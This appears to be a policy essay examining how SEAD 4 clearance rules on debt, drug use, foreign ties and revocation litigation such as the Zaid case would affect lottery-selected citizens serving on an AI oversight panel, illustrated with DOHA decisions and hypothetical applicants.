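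In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people. According to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the list included former President Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, former congresswoman Elizabeth Cheney, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment. That spring Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at law firms whose clients or causes he opposed. In August the administration announced that another 37 officials had lost their clearances, according to Particle.news' *Judge Blocks Trump Order Revoking Mark Zaid's Security Clearance*.

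Zaid sued in May 2025. He had held a clearance for more than two decades, and the government acknowledged in court that agencies had revoked it without any individual process. On December 23, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the President's memorandum against him. Ali held that the court could hear the case because Zaid was challenging the denial of any individual assessment, not the result of one. He found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the sole reason for the revocation. The memorandum referred to the "national interest" but never to national security.

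The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that Zaid was likely to win. It relied on three grounds: retaliation for protected speech, the loss of his chosen career without due process, and interference with his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice. Law & Crime reported that Zaid got his clearance back. But Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke it again for new reasons. Zaid would find it much harder to challenge a revocation made through the ordinary process.

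The law firms have also won. In June 2025 the same court noted in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) that every court to consider one of those orders had permanently blocked it in full. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit scheduled the firms' cases and Zaid's for argument on the morning of May 14, 2026, according to its *Public Advisory* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that Neomi Rao, one of the three judges, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute. Neither the firms' cases nor Zaid's appear in the D.C. Circuit's *Opinions* for July 2026. A ruling for the government could remove much of the protection Zaid won.

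### The government's case for its discretion

According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, the government's appeal brief argued that Article II of the Constitution lets the President control access to classified information and decide who is trustworthy enough to receive it. The brief also argued that courts have no standards for testing predictions about who is trustworthy, even when a complaint is framed as constitutional.

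The argument against judicial review has considerable merit. A judge who wrongly restores a clearance may permanently expose a secret, while a person wrongly refused usually loses a job or an assignment. Officials may also have reasons they cannot explain in open court. If anyone who had criticized the government could get a refusal reviewed by alleging retaliation, judges would decide many of the cases that *Egan* left to security officials. *Lee* directly supports the government's position, since the plaintiff there also raised a free speech claim and lost.

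But *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that at the May hearing the government's lawyer argued that courts could not review an order denying clearances even if it targeted all Catholics or all Hispanics. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the claim extended to revoking a clearance because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe. The case for deferring to expert predictions is weakest where no expert made one, as in Zaid's case. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) describes a brief in which civil liberties groups argue that courts can review retaliatory revocations and that such revocations would discourage lawyers from taking politically sensitive cases.

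### How a panelist would compare with Zaid

Even if Zaid wins his appeal, a panelist in the same position might not. His due process claim rested on damage to his career as a national security lawyer and public attacks on his reputation. A bus driver who served on a panel for six months could return to her old job, so she might have a weaker claim of career damage. Her free speech claim might also be weaker. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. If panelists were special government employees, a critical report might count as such a statement, although their interviews and private opinions would have more protection.

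Time would also be a problem, because a panelist with a six-month term whose case took as long as Zaid's would leave office before she won. His injunction took effect on January 13, 2026, nearly ten months after the President's memorandum came out on March 22, 2025, even though he was an experienced clearance lawyer with prominent counsel and the revocation was unusually public.

A panel would therefore need protection in the law that created it. The D.C. Circuit left this possibility open in *Lee*, where it found no workable standards for review "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion". Congress could require an individual assessment before any revocation, limit the permitted grounds, and give the decision to an agency that the panel does not oversee. It could also let a panelist keep her access during an appeal unless officials showed an immediate danger.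 A stronger law would exempt panelists from the clearance process, as SEAD 4 exempts members of Congress and federal judges. The executive branch would probably argue that any such law intruded on the President's constitutional power, and that argument would be stronger against a more restrictive law.

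## Debt and other money problems

Money problems, which fall under Guideline F of SEAD 4 ("Financial Considerations"), are the most common reason for refusing a clearance. In one count from 2017, they figured in 378 of 486 refusals. A panelist with no criminal record, foreign relatives or history of drug use could still have trouble getting a clearance because of hospital debt.

### Why the government cares about debt

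Under Guideline F, the Security Executive Agent reasons that people who don't pay their bills may lack self-control or judgment, or may be unwilling to follow rules, and so may not protect secrets. Someone who owes more than they can pay also has a stronger motive to break the law for money, and debt can be a sign of another problem, such as gambling or addiction.

The evidence on how money tempts people into espionage comes from those who committed it. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Money was the most common motive throughout, but its share of all recorded motives fell from 45 percent among people who began in the 1980s to 28 percent among those who began in 1990 or later. It was the only or main motive for 37 percent of the later group, compared with 35 percent for divided loyalties.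 Sixty-eight percent of that group received no payment, though about a quarter never managed to pass anything on.

Some of the cases fit the guideline well. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, wanted $50,000 to pay off his debts. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gambled in Las Vegas with money from a man collecting secrets for China. But people also want money for reasons other than debt. Ames later explained that he valued the money less for what it could buy than as a sign that he "was not a failure".

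Herbig's figures also don't measure how much debt raises the risk of spying, because they cover only offenders, not the indebted clearance holders who kept their secrets. Wise (2025) reported for NPR that an estimated 100 million Americans carry health care debt. Even if all 209 offenders had been in debt, almost no one in debt becomes a spy. The government can reasonably answer that even a small increase in risk matters because one spy does enormous damage.

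The argument about character needs different evidence, which DOHA's judges do not require. Once the government proves conduct under any guideline, the judges presume that it bears on the person's fitness for a clearance. The government therefore has to prove the debt, but not that the debtor is likely to mishandle secrets.

### What counts against an applicant and what can outweigh it

| Problem | What raises the concern | What can mitigate it |
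|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debt | Inability or unwillingness to pay, or a history of missed payments | A cause largely beyond the person's control, if they acted responsibly; a good-faith repayment effort; a reasonable, documented dispute |
| Overspending | Heavy debt or repeated late payments from living beyond one's means | Financial counseling from a legitimate source, with clear signs that the problem is coming under control |
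| Taxes | Failure to file or pay federal, state or local income tax, or a fraudulent return | An arrangement with the tax authority that the person is keeping to |
| Gambling | Borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts, or hiding losses | Counseling and repayment, as for other debts |
| Unexplained wealth | A lifestyle or money transfers that known legal income cannot explain | Proof of a legal source |

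The guideline also covers fraud, embezzlement and similar dishonesty. Old problems can count for less, but DOHA's Appeal Board treats a debt as recent as long as it stays unpaid.

To meet the condition about causes beyond a person's control, an applicant must show that something like a job loss, illness or divorce led to the debt, and that they dealt with the debt responsibly afterward. Many applicants prove only one of these. The government can normally prove the debt with a credit report alone.

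### Two security guards who were refused

In January, DOHA administrative judge Hale (2026) refused a clearance to a 56-year-old armed security guard with advanced heart failure in *ISCR Case No. 24-01686* (ISCR marks a contractor's case). The government listed six medical debts totaling $14,257, an $8,002 court judgment and a 2017 bankruptcy. The guard said his employer's health insurance cost too much, so he had bought a private policy through an agent. The insurer stopped paying his bills, and eventually the agent stopped answering his questions.

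The judge accepted much of this. He agreed that the illness was beyond the guard's control and noted that the guard's mortgage and car payments were up to date. He found that the bankruptcy was resolved and that the court judgment probably concerned a son with the same first name. Two of the medical debts no longer appeared on later credit reports, and the guard had settled another after receiving the Statement of Reasons. That left three debts totaling $10,557.

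On two of these debts, the guard had a receipt for a single $50 payment. He testified that he had made more payments but did not prove it, and he showed no payment on the largest debt, $7,675. He submitted single pages from his medical records, but not the insurance policy or any papers about the billing dispute. He admitted that he might have thrown away a creditor's letters. Hale concluded that he had not shown he acted responsibly. Because the payments started after he applied for the clearance, the judge treated them as a reaction to the process, not a good-faith effort to repay.

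The second guard was 32 and had seven consumer debts totaling about $20,751, including a credit card account and a telecommunications bill. Foreman (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00929*, refused him a clearance in May. The guard blamed a lack of steady work and said he planned to deal with the debts now that he had a regular job. Foreman accepted that underemployment had caused the problem but found no evidence that the guard had handled it responsibly.

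This guard had disputed entries on his credit report instead of negotiating with his creditors. He sent in a photograph of a letter listing five accounts that a credit bureau had deleted, but none of the account numbers matched the debts in his case. Even a match might not have helped him, because the Appeal Board does not treat a debt's removal from a credit report as evidence that it was paid. He had also asked for a decision on the written record and never replied to the government's file. Foreman noted that he could not judge the man's sincerity without a hearing.

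### A debtor who was cleared

In *ISCR Case No. 25-00606*, Harvey (2026) granted a clearance in March to a 31-year-old assistant account manager who owed more than either guard. The government alleged seven debts totaling $29,739, the largest from a repossessed car. He had moved to another state in 2019, was unemployed for a month, and divorced the next year. He earned between $26,000 and $32,000 a year until late 2023.

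By the time of the decision, he had paid off one debt and reduced another from $3,037 to $737, and a bank had canceled a third. The other four, totaling $16,816, were unresolved, and he had no payment plan for any of them. Harvey nevertheless found that he had acted responsibly within his limited means. The Appeal Board requires applicants to have a reasonable plan for their debts and to act in a way that shows they mean to carry it out. The plan can deal with one debt at a time, and applicants do not have to be free of debt.

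The timing of his payments probably helped him. He started paying $100 a month on one debt and $50 on another in May 2023, about six months before he joined the contractor and eight months before he applied for the clearance. He kept paying for more than a year and had creditors' records to prove it. He had also filed his taxes on time, and the judge found him candid.

### A nurse with medical bills

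Suppose the lottery picks Denise, a 44-year-old nurse who had emergency surgery two years ago and lost eight weeks' pay. Three bills went to collection: $6,400 from the hospital, $1,900 from the anesthesiologist and $600 from a laboratory. She has paid the hospital $150 a month for ten months. She plans to pay the anesthesiologist next, and she believes her insurer should have paid the laboratory.

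On these facts Denise has a good case. The surgery was beyond her control, she began paying before anyone mentioned a clearance, and her plan is realistic. But she still needs to prove each point. In another refusal, Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00811*, listed the evidence that was missing: bank statements, copies of checks or a creditor's letter to prove payment, correspondence to prove a credible dispute, and settlement offers to prove an attempt to negotiate. Denise's file might look like this.

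| What she must show | Documents |
|---|---|
| The surgery caused the debts | Complete hospital records, itemized bills, and pay stubs showing the eight weeks without pay |
| She is repaying the hospital | The signed agreement and bank statements showing all ten payments |
| She has a plan for the anesthesiologist | A letter proposing terms and a household budget showing when payments will start |
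| She has good reason to dispute the laboratory bill | The insurance policy, the insurer's decision, her dispute letter and any reply |
| Her other finances are in order | A recent credit report, tax transcripts and proof of rent or mortgage payments |

If Denise had left the letters unopened and made two $50 payments only after the lottery notice arrived, her case would look much more like that of the guard with heart failure. The surgery would still explain the debts, but she would have little evidence that she had tried to deal with them.

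Applicants who are late to deal with their debts can still be cleared. In August, Ross (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 26-00136*, cleared a man who had neglected four debts totaling $32,787 and made a serious plan only after he had applied. He had sold a car to help pay off an expensive loan, settled two of the debts and signed an agreement to pay $500 a month on the largest. He also submitted a budget and proof that his income had risen. Medical debts can be easier to resolve because the individual bills are often small. Harvey (2016), in *ISCR Case No. 14-02686*, approved a man with 13 delinquent debts after he had paid eight medical debts and one for child support, together worth $6,936.

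Denise should not rely on her credit report to decide which debts to disclose. In July 2025 a federal court overturned a rule against reporting medical debt, and Medicare Rights Center's *Federal Court Reverses Federal Medical Debt Protections* (2025) urged all states to pass their own protections. Wise reported that more than a dozen states had introduced such laws. In a state with such a law, a medical bill might be in collection without appearing on her report, but she would still have to list it on the SF-86.

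### Whether the guideline penalizes poverty

The case of the guard with heart failure shows why someone might think Guideline F penalizes poverty more than untrustworthiness. Nobody accused him of dishonesty, and his remaining debts came from medical treatment. Responsible conduct under the guideline usually means paying creditors, which is harder for people with little money to spare. At a total of $50 a month, he would have needed more than 17 years to pay off $10,557.

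In June, by comparison, the judge in *ISCR Case No. 25-01124* (Harvey, 2026) cleared a project manager who owed about $123,864, partly from overspending on things like a watch, an engagement ring and foreign travel. The man admitted living beyond his means, but he could afford to send a debt company $1,600 a month, and four of his six debts had settlements in place. The judge did not fully accept his explanation for the debts but approved him because of the repayments. Someone who overspends on a good salary can therefore have a better chance of clearance than someone who falls ill on a low one.

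Defenders of the guideline can reply that it concerns what people do about their debts, not how much money they have. The Appeal Board applied it that way in a 2009 case, in which an applicant living on unemployment compensation was using what little he had to pay some of his debts. The board sent back the judge's decision to deny him a clearance because the judge had not explained what more the applicant could have done.

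A good income does not guarantee approval either. Benson (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-00653*, refused a clearance to a man who reported a monthly income of about $7,000 and expenses of $500. Bankruptcy had cleared his debts of about $73,300, but they came partly from repeated foreign trips, and there was no evidence that he had paid into either of two debt programs. The woman in Harvey's April refusal had a master's degree in business, a lawyer and an adjusted gross income of $182,000 in 2022. That year she missed about six months of car payments and lost the car. She argued, among other things, that a minus sign on her credit report meant the lender owed her $17,039.

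These cases show that the guideline is not simply a test of wealth, but they don't fully answer the objection. None of the people cleared in the 2026 decisions described here was still poor when the judge ruled. The account manager who had once earned $26,000 was by then earning twice that and had married a nurse, and the couple's joint income for 2024 was about $97,000. The man Ross cleared had an extra $4,000 a month, largely because his veteran's disability payments had gone up. Both acted responsibly, but they also had the money to demonstrate it. A handful of contested cases can't show how often poor applicants fail, especially since most applicants never reach a DOHA judge.

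A sponsor could remove some of this disadvantage by paying for a nonprofit credit counselor and for someone to help panelists collect their records. That might have helped the guard with heart failure, who represented himself and submitted incomplete papers. A panelist who has only just started repaying would still lack a year of past payments, but the agency could approve the clearance with a condition, such as submitting regular financial statements.

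## Drug use

People who use illegal drugs cannot get a clearance, though those who stopped years ago often can. Federal law governs the decision, so cannabis counts as an illegal drug even if it was bought from a licensed shop in a state that allows it. A randomly selected panel could easily include people who buy cannabis and have never thought of it as a crime.

### What Guideline H covers

Guideline H of SEAD 4 ("Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse") covers the illegal use of controlled substances, the misuse of medicines, and the use of other substances that impair people. The Security Executive Agent treats these as a concern because drugs can impair a person physically or mentally, and because illegal use raises doubts about whether the person will follow rules. The second reason is why eating a cannabis gummy on a weekend can matter even if it never affected anyone's work.

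Buying or possessing drugs also counts, as does testing positive, being diagnosed with a substance use disorder, failing to finish prescribed treatment or failing to commit "clearly and convincingly" to stopping. Walsh and colleagues add two risks that an ordinary citizen might not expect. Some products sold as CBD, a cannabis extract, contain enough THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, to cause a positive test. Living with someone who uses illegal drugs can also raise concerns about the applicant's own conduct.

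Four conditions can mitigate the concern:

- The use was long ago, infrequent or in circumstances unlikely to recur, and it casts no doubt on the person's current reliability.
- The person acknowledges the problem, shows what they have done about it and has established a pattern of abstinence. Evidence can include avoiding the people and places connected with the drug use, and signing a statement of intent to abstain which accepts that any future use is grounds for losing eligibility.
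- The person abused a prescription drug after a severe or prolonged illness for which a doctor had prescribed it, and has stopped.
- The person has completed a prescribed treatment program without a relapse, and a qualified medical professional gives a favorable prognosis.

### Past use, current use and use after applying

The timing of drug use matters as much as the amount.

| Situation | How the rules treat it | What can help |
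|---|---|---|
| Stopped before applying | Relevant, but not an automatic bar | Time, infrequent use and evidence that it will not recur |
| Still using | No agency may grant a clearance or waive the bar | Stopping, then building a record of abstinence |
| Used after applying or while holding a clearance | A sign of poor judgment, since the person should have known better | The same evidence as for past use, but it has more to overcome |

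Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the main guidance on past cannabis use in December 2021. Under it, past recreational use can be relevant to a clearance decision but is "not determinative". Adjudicators should consider how often the person used cannabis and whether they can show that they are unlikely to use it again, for instance by signing a statement. ClearanceJobs' *Director of National Intelligence Gives Clarification on Marijuana Issues and Clearance Holders* (2022) called this a significant step away from the earlier expectation of one to two years' abstinence.

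The guidance also encouraged agencies to tell applicants to avoid cannabis from the start of vetting, when they sign the certification on the SF-86. Using cannabis the night after signing is therefore worse for an applicant than using it the night before.

Continued drug use can contribute to the refusal of a clearance, as in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-01543* (2025). The applicant had used cannabis from 2005 until the government issued its Statement of Reasons in October 2024, including after he applied, and the government alleged that he intended to continue. He had also used hallucinogenic mushrooms until October 2023 and had serious tax problems. After a judge refused him a clearance, he promised on appeal to give up all federally illegal drugs. The Appeal Board could not consider this promise because it was new evidence, and the Board upheld the refusal.

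### The Bond Amendment

The bar on current users comes from the Bond Amendment, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, which since January 2008 has prohibited federal agency heads from granting or renewing a clearance for "an unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict". The CIA's *Bond Amendment* notes that this prohibition applies to all clearances, so a panelist could not avoid it by seeking a Secret clearance instead of Top Secret.

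The statute covers federal officers and employees, military personnel and contractors' staff. SEAD 4 extends the bar to everyone who needs eligibility, which would include a panelist serving as an independent consultant. For that panelist, the bar might come only from the directive, which the Director of National Intelligence could change without Congress. A panelist who became a special government employee would probably fall under the statute.

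SEAD 4 defines "addict" and "controlled substance" but not "unlawful user", so it doesn't specify how long after last using drugs a person stops being an unlawful user. Security officials can read the term broadly. In the Department of Energy's *OHA Case No. PSH-25-0029* (2025), the department's security office invoked the bar against someone who admitted in June 2024 to using cocaine twice between March and May 2024. Cocaine is likely to worry officials more than cannabis, but the case suggests that a few weeks without drug use may not be enough to avoid the bar.

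The Bond Amendment has further restrictions for Sensitive Compartmented Information, special access programs and Restricted Data, any of which an AI panel might need. They apply to a person who:

- was convicted in a US court, sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year of that sentence;
- received a dishonorable discharge or dismissal from the armed forces; or
- is mentally incompetent, which SEAD 4 takes to mean that a court or administrative agency has declared them so.

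Agencies can waive these three restrictions. The adjudicator first decides the case under the ordinary guidelines. If the person would have been approved without the restriction, the agency may grant a "meritorious waiver". Congress receives an annual report on these waivers. A panelist who served two years in federal prison in her twenties could get a Secret clearance without a waiver, but she would need one to see compartmented material. Adjudicators check for these restrictions in every case and record any they find, even if the person does not yet need the more sensitive access.

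### Two cannabis users before DOHA

Two DOHA decisions from April 2026 show how judges weigh past cannabis use. *ISCR Case No. 25-00078* (Borgstrom, 2026) concerned a 34-year-old delivery driver and former Marine whom a contractor wanted to hire as a background investigator. He had used cannabis about ten times a year from 2016 to mid-2018, then about three times a year until June 2023. He didn't report this use on his security questionnaire but volunteered it at his interview, and the judge accepted that he had believed it was legal.

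The driver had strong evidence that he had stopped using marijuana. He passed hair tests in January and August 2025, took a four-hour course on marijuana, signed statements of intent to abstain and no longer saw the people he had used it with. Borgstrom found the drug concern mitigated, citing this evidence and no drug involvement since June 2023. Borgstrom still refused the clearance because of the driver's unpaid taxes and other debts.

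The other applicant was a 41-year-old welder. Harvey (2026) found in *ISCR Case No. 25-00726* that he had used cannabis about five times a week from 2002 to February 2024, despite convictions for possessing it in 2013 and 2014. He stopped three or four weeks before a drug test for his job and said he did not intend to use it again. His managers praised his work. By the time of the decision he had apparently gone two years without cannabis, but Harvey held that this was not "a sufficient period of abstinence", especially since the convictions had not stopped him. Harvey refused the clearance because of the drug use and unfiled tax returns, but wrote that the welder might well qualify in the future.

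The rates they admitted imply that the driver had used cannabis about 40 times in his life and the welder more than 5,000 times. That difference probably mattered more than the extra months the driver had gone without using it. The Appeal Board has never set a "bright line" for how recent is too recent, and it has said that in some cases recreational cannabis use should count little or not at all against a person's judgment.

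The driver applied only about three months after he last used cannabis, and most of his nearly three years of abstinence came while the case was pending. The decision therefore doesn't show that a judge would have cleared him of the drug concern after six months, so it offers limited reassurance for a panel.

### Cannabis policy in late 2026

The federal government has eased its controls on medical cannabis without changing the clearance rules. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with the tightest controls on Schedule I. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis products from Schedule I to Schedule III if they were approved by the Food and Drug Administration or regulated under a state medical license. Recreational cannabis stayed in Schedule I.

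The department also opened a hearing on moving all other cannabis to Schedule III. The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists transcripts for 11 days of hearings and an order for written briefs afterward. The agency filed its final brief in November (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). Medical cannabis has moved faster. The DEA began approving medical marijuana dispensaries in October (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*), and a court ruled against some of the agency's limits on medical cannabis in late November (Angell, 2026, *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions*).

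Cannabis still falls under Guideline H, which covers controlled substances in all five schedules. *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concluded that the April order had "no practical impact" on clearance holders or people appealing a refusal. The guidelines had not changed since 2017, and applicants still could not use medical cannabis even where state law permits it.

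Medical marijuana patients can argue that their use is legal, since both Guideline H and the Bond Amendment concern illegal use, and people legally take other Schedule III drugs, such as testosterone, with a prescription. Harvey noted before the order that a move to Schedule III would permit possession and use of marijuana by prescription. But a state medical card is not necessarily a prescription under federal law, and adjudicators must resolve doubt against the applicant. A patient would be unwise to rely on this argument until the Director of National Intelligence addresses it.

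Some members of Congress want to change the clearance rules directly. *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell, 2026) reported in September on a bipartisan House bill, the CURE Act, that would stop agencies from refusing clearances over past cannabis use. A Senate companion bill would also exempt cannabis from the "blanket denial" in the clearance statutes, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes the DOOBIE Act*. That exemption could help people whose use is too recent to count as past.

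### A cook who used cannabis last month

Suppose the lottery picks Theo, a 33-year-old cook in a state where recreational cannabis is legal. He buys gummies from a licensed shop and takes one about twice a month, most recently three weeks ago. He has never failed a drug test or been in trouble with the police, and he first heard of security clearances from the lottery letter.

If Theo plans to continue, he cannot be cleared, and no agency can make an exception for him. If he stops today, his position improves, but an agency could still treat him as a current user because his last gummy was so recent. He should sign a statement of intent to abstain, but that alone would probably not be enough, because SEAD 4 lists it as evidence of "a pattern of abstinence" and three weeks is too short to establish one. He would also have to list his cannabis use and purchases on the SF-86.

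The time the investigation takes would help Theo, because the adjudicator considers his record as it stands on the day of the decision. After the paperwork and an investigation of average length, he might have gone three or four months without cannabis. An agency that interprets the 2021 guidance generously could approve him then, given how little he used, but a more cautious one might want a year. The welder stopped about as long before applying as Theo would have, and two years without cannabis were not enough in his case, but he had used it far more often and had ignored two convictions.

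So six months to a year of abstinence seems a reasonable guess for someone like Theo, and two years or more for someone who used cannabis most days. No published rule guarantees that either period is enough, and Walsh and colleagues warn that some agencies may require longer, especially for higher-level positions. A panel with a six-month term might finish before Theo could join it.

Theo's past drug use reveals little about his respect for rules. He bought a product that his state licenses and taxes, and unlike most clearance applicants, he had no career plans that gave him a reason to check federal law. His conduct after someone explains the rule is much better evidence. The argument for making him wait is that officials have only his word that he will stop, and a person who breaks that promise may break others.

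A sponsor could therefore explain the rule in the first invitation, months before the final draw, so that people who want to serve can stop using drugs early. Some would decline instead, making the panel a little less representative. Once Theo had clearly stopped, the agency could also approve him with a condition, such as regular drug tests during his term. If he needed more time, the organizers could hold a seat for him on a later panel.

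## Foreign relatives, contacts and citizenship

Two of SEAD 4's guidelines cover an applicant's links to other countries. Guideline B ("Foreign Influence") concerns ties that someone else could exploit, such as a mother living in a country that spies on the United States. Guideline C ("Foreign Preference") concerns the applicant's own acts, such as taking a post in a foreign army. An applicant can satisfy one and fail the other. ClearanceJobs lists foreign influence among the top causes of refusal.

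| | Guideline B | Guideline C |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Divided allegiance, or a foreign tie that makes the applicant open to manipulation or pressure | Conduct that shows a preference for another country |
| Examples | Parents, friends or business partners abroad; risky ties through a housemate; substantial foreign property | Hiding a foreign passport; entering or leaving the United States without a US passport; seeking a foreign government job |
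| What can help | Contact that is both casual and infrequent; a relationship unlikely to force a choice between countries; deep ties in the United States | Foreign citizenship that comes only from birth or parentage; willingness to renounce it; official approval of the activity |

### Heightened risk and the country involved

Having a relative abroad does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Under Guideline B, the contact must create a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. Harvey (2025) explained in *ISCR Case No. 25-00612* that a heightened risk is greater than the normal risk of having family under any foreign government.

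The country therefore matters a great deal. Judges consider whether its government is authoritarian, collects intelligence against the United States or abuses human rights, and whether terrorists operate there. They also ask whether the relative works for that government or depends on it. Walsh and colleagues stress that there is no country blacklist. But if a country's policies consistently threaten US security, an applicant with relatives there has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion, a standard the Appeal Board repeated in *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026).

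If the risk is heightened, the adjudicator weighs it against the applicant's ties to the United States, including family, home, work and years of residence. Judges presume that applicants care about their close relatives and their spouse's immediate family unless the applicant shows otherwise. Calling less often is unlikely to rebut that presumption, since the Appeal Board has treated contact every two or three months as frequent.

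How much concern property and business interests raise depends more on their size and the applicant's control over them. In the Harvey case, the applicant's wife owned an apartment in Turkey worth about $69,000. The apartment did not count as a concern because the applicant did not control it and nobody could use it to pressure him.

### What dual citizenship does and does not do

A panelist must be a US citizen but can also be a citizen of another country. The Security Executive Agent does not treat dual citizenship as disqualifying unless there is an objective sign that it conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to conceal it. Before 2017, some departments, including Defense, made applicants renounce their other citizenship or give up their foreign passport. The government-wide rules no longer require either, but Walsh and colleagues warn that individual agencies may set stricter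 standards.

Dual citizens must disclose a foreign passport and use their US one to enter and leave the United States. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01240*, decided in August, Harvey (2026) considered a translator who had renewed his Iraqi passport after becoming an American. The man had answered "no" when the questionnaire asked whether another country had ever issued him a passport. Harvey accepted that the man wanted the passport so he could visit his family more safely, and found the concern under Guideline C (foreign preference) mitigated. He still refused the clearance because of the man's relatives in Iraq, his $109,131 of debts and his false answers about those debts. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, decided in June, Harvey (2026) also found the Guideline C concern mitigated, but not the concern under Guideline B (foreign influence).

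Pietrowicz (2025), a State Department attorney writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Pick a Side* for a stricter rule that would bar dual citizens from classified information altogether. This would exclude a panelist whose only foreign tie was an Irish passport obtained through a grandparent.

### A husband with in-laws in China

The applicant in the Appeal Board's February 2026 decision was in his mid-40s and had met his Chinese wife through a dating site in 2010. She moved to the United States the next year and became a citizen in 2022. They had a 12-year-old son with a disability, a home and about $400,000 in US assets.

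Her parents in China were retired, and the applicant had little contact with them because they had no language in common. She also had two aunts, two cousins and a friend there. She had given money to one of the cousins, though the applicant disputed the amount and described it as gifts. For about a year before she emigrated, she had done administrative work on construction permits as a contractor for a local government office.

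An administrative judge approved him in December 2025, finding that his wife had "minimal contact" with her family. The government appealed, and the board reversed the decision. His wife had cut her video chats with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared that he would lose his job. The board did not count this in his favor because the relationship itself had not changed. She also spoke every week to a cousin who had grown up with her like a sister, and the judge had not discussed that relationship.

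The board decided that the couple's home, savings and child did not meet the very heavy burden. It also wrote that "Applicant's conduct and character are not an issue in this case."

### A linguist with family in Iraq

The man in Harvey's December 2025 decision was 49 and wanted to work as a linguist for a contractor. He had worked for an international organization in Iraq until militias threatened him. Kidnappers took him around 2005 and received a $20,000 ransom. He came to the United States as a refugee in 2008 and became a citizen in 2013.

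His ties to Iraq were much closer than the husband's to China. His wife and two daughters, all US citizens, had lived in Iraq since 2023, partly because school and living costs were lower. One half-brother was a high-ranking official, and another served in the army and guarded a senior official. His niece was an army medical assistant, and his aunt and sister-in-law worked for the government. A college friend, whom he contacted once or twice a month, worked for Iraqi intelligence.

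He sent about $700 a month to his wife and $200 to his mother, who had dementia and no income. Harvey counted this support in his favor, called him "a patriotic American" and excused two unpaid business debts totaling about $28,500. But Harvey refused the clearance because terrorists or criminals could threaten the man's family to get classified information from him. The US government does not regard Iraq as hostile, so the violence there mattered more to the outcome than its foreign policy.

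### A pharmacist who calls her parents in China

Suppose the lottery picks Mei, a 41-year-old pharmacist who moved from China at 24 and became a US citizen ten years ago. She has an American husband, two children, a house and no debts. She calls her retired parents in Wuhan every Sunday and sends them $300 each Lunar New Year. She has only a US passport.

She should have no trouble under Guideline C but would probably fail under Guideline B. Her contact is with her own parents rather than her in-laws, and weekly calls are neither casual nor infrequent. Her parents never worked for the state, which might help a little, but the Appeal Board has held that relatives' obscurity is not a meaningful measure of the risk.

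If Mei stopped calling her parents after the lottery letter arrived, she would upset them and probably gain nothing. She could bring them to live in the United States, but that is a lot to ask for six months on a panel. She would do best to report every contact fully, because failing to disclose one is a separate security concern. Walsh and colleagues advise applicants who don't know some details about a foreign contact to explain this on the form, and usually not to ask the contact for them.

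Suppose the lottery also picks Daniel, who has the same job and family but whose parents live in Toronto, and who also calls them every Sunday. Canada is unlikely to create a heightened risk, so he would probably never have to prove that his American ties outweigh his Canadian ones. The translator in Harvey's August case had two sons living in Canada, and the government did not list them among its concerns. Daniel's case would be harder if his mother worked for Canadian intelligence, because Guideline B also covers friendly countries, some of which have spied on the United States.

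Mei and Daniel have behaved the same way, so this ground differs from debt and drug use, where the concern is usually something the applicant did and can start to put right. Denise, the nurse with medical bills, can keep paying the hospital, and Theo can give up cannabis. The only thing Mei could change is how close she is to her parents, and waiting a year would not help her much.

Business ties are easier to end than family ties. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) cleared a Spanish-born professor who had founded companies with two former students from China and advised bodies funded by the Spanish government. The professor resigned from two advisory boards on April 1, about two weeks after his hearing, and his remaining ties to the companies were small by then. His parents still lived in Spain and he saw them about twice a year, but the government offered no evidence about Spain and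 Hale found no heightened risk there. Hale counted the late resignations in the professor's favor, whereas the husband got no credit for his wife's reduced calls. The difference makes some sense, because calling relatives less often doesn't end the relationship as resigning does, but it favors people whose foreign ties are professional.

### Evidence of unequal outcomes

SEAD 4 forbids discrimination based on national origin, and Guideline B applies to anyone with relevant foreign ties, wherever they were born. In practice, though, Guideline B is bound to affect immigrants and their families most.

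The most useful figures come from a Bloomberg News analysis reprinted in the South China Morning Post's *Suspected of spying for just being Chinese*. The analysis covered more than 26,000 contractor decisions since 1996 and compared refusal rates by the country to which applicants had ties.

| Applicant's ties | Refused, 2000–2009 | Refused, 2010–October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 61% |
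| All other countries | 44% | 34% |
| Iran | 64% | 48% |
| Russia | 52% | 45% |

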